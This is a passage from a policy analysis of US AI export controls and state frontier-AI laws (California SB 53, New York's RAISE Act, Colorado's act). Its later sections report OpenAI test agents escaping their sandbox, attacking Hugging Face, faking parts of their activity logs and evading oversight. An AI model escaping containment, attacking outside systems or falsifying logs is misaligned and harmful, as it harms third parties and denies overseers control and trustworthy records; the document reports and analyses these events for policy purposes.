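By 2027 a single approved operator could therefore have had more than six times as many chips in a country as the national cap allowed everyone else combined. But approval required operators to do without advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, meet security standards close to those for sensitive US government data, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. An operator from the middle group also needed its government to reach an arrangement with the US government first.

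### The control on model weights

The rule also required a BIS licence to export the weights of any closed AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 had used for its reporting duty. BIS would normally have refused a licence to send the weights to any company headquartered outside the United States and the favoured group.

The threshold could rise over time because BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model. Each improvement in open models would therefore have released some closed ones from control. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download an equally good model. The control applied to copies of the weights, so approved operators could still let customers abroad use a model over the internet.

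### The arguments over the rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule on national security grounds. It cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could help with military and intelligence work, make weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to develop, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The document also predicted large benefits for health care and education if trustworthy operators ran the models securely. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, says the rule aimed to keep adversaries from getting what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

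A control aimed only at China leaves a gap, because chips can go to a third country first. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is an example. Singapore was in the rule's middle group of countries, so from May 2025 Megaspeed would have needed a licence or an approval to receive more than about 1,700 H100s a year. That would have given BIS a reason to ask who Megaspeed's customers were. But the rule would not have covered the company's earlier purchases, and officials could still have approved a well-prepared application.

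Nvidia objected on the day of the release, arguing that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary computers and weaken American companies by pushing buyers towards other suppliers. Oracle, a large cloud provider, predicted that Chinese competitors would take much of the world market. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries under a cap would turn to China for AI infrastructure.

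Allied governments disliked the ranking. The favoured group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out countries such as Poland and Portugal. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted some members' access to chips, and said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split was also awkward for the single market, because a Polish company would have faced limits in Germany that did not apply to its German competitors.

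The new administration took up both complaints. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted by Jenner & Block. It also objected that the rule gave dozens of countries "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks.

The allies' objection was the stronger one. BIS had little security reason to treat Poland so differently from Spain, and it could have answered the complaint by adding countries to its list of favoured partners. The warning about Chinese suppliers was less convincing for the near term, because China was struggling to make enough advanced chips for its own companies. The caps were less harmful to large, well-run operators than they appear from the headline figure, but those operators would have needed BIS to process their applications quickly, and BIS had never run a scheme of this size.

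### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS had delayed compliance by four months so that companies could study and comment on the rule. The delay also gave the next administration time to stop the rule before companies had adapted to it. Reed Smith reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised a formal notice of rescission. BIS published three guidance documents alongside the announcement, and Kharon read them as a narrower effort aimed at China.

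The formal notice did not appear for a year and a half. BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology, according to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it about two weeks later.

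Until BIS published an amendment, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the caps, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Exporters' only basis for ignoring these provisions was a press release.

### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that press release was a rule. The question matters because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

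GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It first distinguished the planned rescission of the rule from the decision not to enforce it, which the press release had announced together.

GAO found that it was too early to review the rescission. The Commerce Department had told GAO in January that it had only started the process and that the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO knew of no further steps towards repeal, so there was no final action for Congress to consider. The press release had been vague. One version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" one.

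The decision not to enforce was different because it already applied. GAO tested it against the legal definition of a rule, which has three parts:

- **It must be a statement by an agency.** Commerce had issued the press release using its own powers under the 2018 Act, so it was not merely passing on a decision by the president.
- **It must look to the future.** The policy told every company covered by the diffusion rule how Commerce would behave from then on.
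- **It must carry out or set policy, or describe how the agency works.** Commerce had told its staff to stop enforcing a whole regulation because it considered the regulation "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

Commerce replied that the policy was not final under the test federal courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency. GAO rejected that test because the Act concerns Congress's oversight of agencies, not who may go to court. GAO also contrasted the policy with a draft that NIST had published for comment and planned to revise. Commerce had given a definite instruction without asking for comment.

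Most of the remaining dispute was about the Act's exemption for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its policy to earlier decisions about how to use enforcement staff, such as the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal entry. GAO had exempted that policy because the immigration laws imposed the same duties before and after it. Under Commerce's policy, by contrast, companies in practice no longer had to obtain the diffusion rule's new licences or file its reports, and they could not use its new exceptions.

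GAO found a closer parallel in a January 2026 case, in which the credit union regulator had dropped a reporting requirement through a press statement. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undercut its argument that the policy was an internal matter. GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the policy to Congress before it took effect.

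The reasoning is persuasive, but GAO cannot make an agency comply. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, so exporters had to decide how much risk to take. Most had little to fear because the agency had promised in a press release not to pursue them, though that promise would protect them less than a repeal if a later administration took a different view.

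On 18 May Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate has previously treated such publication as the start of the period for a disapproval resolution. A resolution would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy if both houses had passed it and Trump had signed it or Congress had overridden his veto. No resolution took effect, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

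### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The long delay also created doubt about an older control. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. The diffusion rule rewrote this control. Because the fastest chips would now need a licence for every destination, the new text kept the separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies in such countries only for a slower class of chip. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could argue that no working rule covered a shipment of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

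BIS rejected that argument on 31 May 2026, in guidance stating that the 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were. The guidance resolved an ambiguity caused by the rollback of the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Accounts differed on whether BIS had closed a gap or only restated the law. Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, thought the guidance suggested that American companies had already sold chips illicitly to Chinese subsidiaries, and blamed Commerce for failing to regulate the trade.

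Either the 2023 requirement had lapsed and BIS had accidentally left an opening for a year, or it had applied all along and BIS had allowed enough confusion that it needed to issue weekend guidance to say so. Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* pointed out that the guidance did not make data centres switch off chips they already had, or stop suppliers from servicing them.

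### The formal rescission of November 2026

BIS finally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the national caps. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights.

BIS kept two parts of the rule. One is an exception that lets private companies send chips abroad for manufacturing and storage without a licence, provided the chips are not ultimately for China or another embargoed country. The other is the worldwide reach of US controls on chips made abroad with American technology, without which the new licence requirements would be much easier to avoid.

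The new document repeals the diffusion rule and partly replaces it. BIS now requires licences for five countries from the rule's middle group, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion, but it has not set national caps for them. Most of the other countries in the middle group return to their position before January 2025.

The government has also shown that it can restrict access to a model without the control on weights. Its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were stricter in one respect than the diffusion rule, which did not restrict ordinary use over the internet. The administration lifted the restrictions by 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

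### Country deals and the export programme

The administration had begun to negotiate with individual governments. Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule, and that week the United States reached AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati agreement included plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Exports of advanced chips to both countries already required licences under the 2023 controls, so Washington could bargain over access to chips even without the diffusion rule.

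In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, the Emirati company that signed the Seoul commitments, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. At the B200's TPP of 36,000, each allowance is 1.26 billion, well above the diffusion rule's cap for a whole country. But the rule would have let a nationally approved operator install more than three times that amount by the end of 2026. The volumes in these first licences therefore did not depart much from what Biden's officials had planned for trusted operators.

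The larger change was from published rules to negotiated deals. Under the diffusion rule, a company in Kenya or Chile could have read the conditions and applied. A negotiated deal can fit one country's circumstances and win investment in return, but its terms depend on what the president wants from that government at the time, so other governments cannot easily tell what they would have to offer.

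The administration also set out to promote exports. An order of July 2025 required Commerce to create an American AI Exports Program within 90 days, to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries (White House, 2025). Commerce launched the program on 21 October (*U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts). Groups of companies put together "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data centres with data systems, models, security and applications. Commerce selects some of these packages for government support. It planned to offer allies and partners a "menu of priority AI export packages", according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*.

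The programme does not limit how many chips a country may have, and participating companies must still follow the export controls. It addresses the complaint that the diffusion rule would drive buyers to China, but it does little to stop chips being passed on once they are abroad. That is left to the November rule and any conditions officials write into individual licences.

The diffusion rule counts as replaced. It existed only on paper from May 2025 until November 2026, and targeted licence requirements and country deals now address the same problem. It rested on the same statute as the China controls and had a similar security rationale. Unlike them, it restricted sales to friendly countries, which turned American industry and allied governments against it before anyone had to comply.

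## State AI laws in California, New York and Colorado

The administration could stop the diffusion rule with a press release because one of its own agencies had written it, but it cannot do that to a state law. California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's, but the governor had it cut back until it resembled California's law. Colorado acted first, passing a broad law in 2024 on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Its legislature delayed that law and then replaced it before it took effect.

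### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed the state to sue them over harm that followed from a breach.

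OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments, and Elon Musk backed it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about it, which is unusual for a state bill, and called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical".

Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might "give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other critics argued that as training methods improved, the fixed threshold might catch routine work and miss smaller models that had become dangerous. This was a fair technical objection, but it applies almost equally to the law Newsom signed a year later, which uses the same 10^26 figure.

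### How SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design and publish their own safety practices, and the state would gain ways to check their claims. Senator Scott Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and rebuilt it around the report in July, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

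Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. One draft still required independent audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final text has no audit requirement. The Senate approved it by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the loss of the bill's safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

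The companies disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and OpenAI publicly asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as already complying with California's rules. Once the bill was law, Meta called it a positive step. Trade associations stayed opposed, arguing mostly that Congress should set the rules. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including Encode, which had also campaigned for SB 1047.

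By then the large developers had less reason to fear the bill, because it required roughly what they had promised at Seoul in 2024 and most of them were already publishing safety frameworks. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings but added that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent and insufficient.

### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

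The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

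A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and then comply with it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months;
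- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The state sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer chooses its own risk thresholds and may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a developer that breaks its current framework violates the law, whereas the Seoul commitments were unenforceable. Only the Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

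The whistleblower provisions bar developers from retaliating against employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

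These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrowing to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But that law covers reports of illegal conduct, and an engineer may see something dangerous that breaks no rule.

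### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Its author in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat. In September both bills still needed a governor's signature, and Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) covered them together. The RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, because it prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

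Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to sign the act. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it early the next year, and Hochul used this custom to bring the act close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and defined large developers by annual revenue instead of spending on training. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states.

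| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Financial threshold | $100 million to train the model | $500 million in annual revenue, for most duties | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
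| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | None | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The amended act is still a little stronger than SB 53 in places. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and write some of the detailed rules. However, it has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

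Industry was divided here too. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the compromise act when Hochul signed it, while asking for a federal law. But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen Bores, who wrote the original bill and was running for Congress, as the first candidate it would try to defeat.

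Illinois has since followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as frontier-AI oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

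### Colorado's act on high-risk systems

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made or substantially contributed to "consequential" decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services. Anyone who built such a system was a developer, and anyone who used one on people was a deployer, including a hospital or landlord using software it had bought.

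Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which roughly means unlawfully treating people differently because of race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. Developers had to tell their customers about a system's training data, limits and known risks. A developer that learned its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the Attorney General.

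Deployers had more duties. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes their duty to have a risk-management programme. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year and tell people when a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them. Anyone turned down could ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where feasible. The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of these duties, and only the Attorney General could enforce it.

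Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He worried that compliance would be complicated and that a patchwork of state laws would deter innovation. He also disliked a duty that covered the results of using a system regardless of the user's intent. Technology companies and investors made similar complaints, and start-ups said they could not afford the paperwork.

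The act was due to take effect in February 2026, and Polis had asked legislators to revise it before then. They tried and failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they again could not agree on a new text, so they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in federal court, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the old act, told CBS News that it "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a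 little ahead of his time.

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences consequential decisions. The list of decisions in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) is much the same as before, from employment and housing to health care and essential government services. What changed is what a company must do:

| | Act of 2024 | Law of 2026 |
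|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yearly | None |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, where feasible | Yes |
| Records and documentation | Extensive | Narrower |
| Start | February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) highlights the end of the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination. Older civil rights laws still prohibit discrimination against job applicants, whether or not an employer uses software. But under the new law, companies no longer have to test for discrimination in advance, as the 2024 act required, so an applicant who has received a notice has to suspect it and pursue it.

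Colorado's lighter replacement law is not quite settled. The Attorney General must adopt rules on its disclosure requirements by 1 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit might delay the law's start.

Colorado would very likely have weakened its law under any president, though it is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed. Polis stated his objections eight months before Trump took office, legislators had spent a year trying to rewrite the act before xAI sued, and a bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Federal pressure probably helped determine the timing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation,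 reflected in the administration's attempts to override state laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act.

The 2024 act counts as replaced, since the new law deals with the same decisions through substantially different duties.

### The first complaint under SB 53

The first accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's missing web page a year earlier, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards called for in its own framework. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity category, and the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators or hiding what it can do.

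OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model both posed a high cyber risk and could work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for that long. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world rankings for autonomous tasks. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

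The dispute showed one reason that rules companies write for themselves are hard to enforce. To win a penalty, the state has to persuade a court that the company misread its own document, which is harder when the document is vague. The state could ask for more precise frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early.

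California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a confidential channel for incident reports and risk summaries (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). SB 53 exempts these filings from public-records requests. The office's first yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, isn't due until January 2027, so outsiders have had no way to tell throughout the law's first year whether companies were reporting anything. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, at a hearing on 10 August. California has announced no penalty under the law.

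### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's committee met because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had disclosed the incident voluntarily.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyzes element by element. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied the most capable model in California and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it.

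Only the fourth kind needs no injury. It has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it happened demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED read the second element as excluding OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably satisfied it, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text. They were less sure about the first element, deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published more than two weeks after the hearing, found that the agents had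 faked parts of their activity logs, which considerably strengthens the case for deception.

The third element remains the hardest to meet. The agents injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold. One could still argue that the danger of something worse had grown, because several hundred agents attacked an outside company without their developer noticing. A company deciding for itself whether to report will be slow to accept that argument.

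New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, including the gap. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that these laws require a report only after someone has established that a model both deceived its developer and became more dangerous. Regulators want reports so they can find out whether those things happened. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those in unreleased models, and would let agencies adjust the list of reportable incidents over time.

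OpenAI came to share part of this view. Less than a month after disclosing the break-in, the company said that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that it had paused some work on the model (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in late August the company asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* pointed out the irony that OpenAI had previously opposed the law. The request may well have been sincere, though stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

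### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's non-profit and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53.

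Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's summary of the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it has publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

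Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to passages quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office.

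The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and making misleading statements about safety. SB 53 prohibits much the same conduct where it concerns catastrophic risk or a published framework. The law's rules on frameworks, unlike those on incident reports, apply even if no one was hurt. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

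The likeliest reason for leading with the older laws is that they offer more. SB 53 gives the Attorney General only money, up to $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law the penalty is just $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would need to prove 200 violations against both defendants to reach the same million:

200 × 2 × $2,500 = $1,000,000

A court can also order a company to change its practices and pay back what it gained from them, and Bonta is asking for both. A binding order on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its models would matter much more to a company of its size than a fine. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to argue over whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident".

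These general laws are weak because they are vague. A judge will have to decide whether careless software testing is a nuisance, with little precedent for AI and no statutory standard for how a developer should contain its agents. OpenAI has not yet had to answer the allegations in court. Florida, whose politics are very different from California's, had already sued OpenAI under its own general trade practices law over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

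### Too weak or too burdensome

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor, under which a company adopts a voluntary plan of its choice, is honest about it and doesn't violate it. Wiener and several safety advocates now think the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the break-in. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state policy about two years ahead.

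Nobody can know whether an annual audit would have prevented the escape, since an auditor could easily have missed the unknown software flaw that the agents exploited. The argument for audits is stronger for the investigation afterwards, because a statutory auditor would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask questions. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's terms. They examined an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to judge how effective its safeguards or its response had been.

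Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. Those reviews don't cover the definition of an incident, which has caused most of the problems so far. The emergency office defended that definition, saying the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Wiener regretted the veto but told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

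Another defence is that a limited law is a sensible start when nobody knows enough to write a stricter one. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave the public exposed. This is reasonable, but it makes the reporting gap more serious, because a law meant to gather evidence has to capture the most informative events and SB 53 did not capture the biggest one of its first year.

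Critics who find the state laws too burdensome mostly object that there are several of them. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that Washington was the better place to regulate. Newsom had found SB 1047 too broad and insufficiently based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

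The burden on frontier developers looks small. The same definitions apply in all three states, and a company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can meet California's 15-day one. SB 53 also lets developers use an existing safety report instead of writing a new document. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give the three states something close to a national rule. The complaint was stronger in Colorado, because the 2024 act would have required risk programmes and yearly assessments from thousands of businesses that had never built an AI system.

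### Passing a law and keeping it

Colorado's act fared worse than pledges with no legal force, even though it was a statute with binding requirements, which should have been the hardest kind of measure to undo. A legislature can change or repeal a statute it has passed, and Colorado's had doubts about this one from the beginning.

Colorado's AI act failed in large part because of the long wait between its signing and its start date. The state originally allowed about 20 months, then added five more. That gave opponents three legislative sessions to seek changes before the people the act was meant to help had received any notices or won any appeals they might have fought to keep. California allowed three months for SB 53. By the time the administration's campaign against state laws was well under way, developers were already publishing the documents SB 53 required, so repeal would have saved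 them little. The AI diffusion rule had failed in much the same way as Colorado's act, during the period it gave companies to prepare.

California also wrote its law to limit opposition. SB 53 applies in full to perhaps a dozen rich companies, one of which endorsed it, and it mostly requires what they had already promised to do. Wiener had learned from Newsom's earlier veto what the governor would not sign, and he left nearly all of it out of the final text. New York took the same approach after Hochul insisted. Colorado's legislators passed a stronger law first and negotiated afterwards, when they could offer little except to give up parts of it.

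SB 53 did not exist in January 2025, but it counts as kept because it has operated under a hostile administration for almost a year and does what it was written to do. The RAISE Act cannot be judged until it takes effect. California passed SB 53 by keeping it narrow, and the drawback became obvious in July 2026, when the law did not require a report of the first serious incident, a break-in. Still, a law in force can be strengthened, and after the break-in one of SB 53's former opponents was asking the state to do that, whereas all the bargaining over Colorado's act was about what to remove.

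Congress could still preempt state AI laws. Under its closing provisions, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and The New Republic noted that the law became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it.

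## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his own authority, but he cannot revoke California's SB 53. The Constitution places its own text, treaties and the laws Congress passes above state law. State attorneys general don't take instructions from the president. As ArcaMax wrote in March 2026, only Congress can preempt state laws.

### The routes open to Washington

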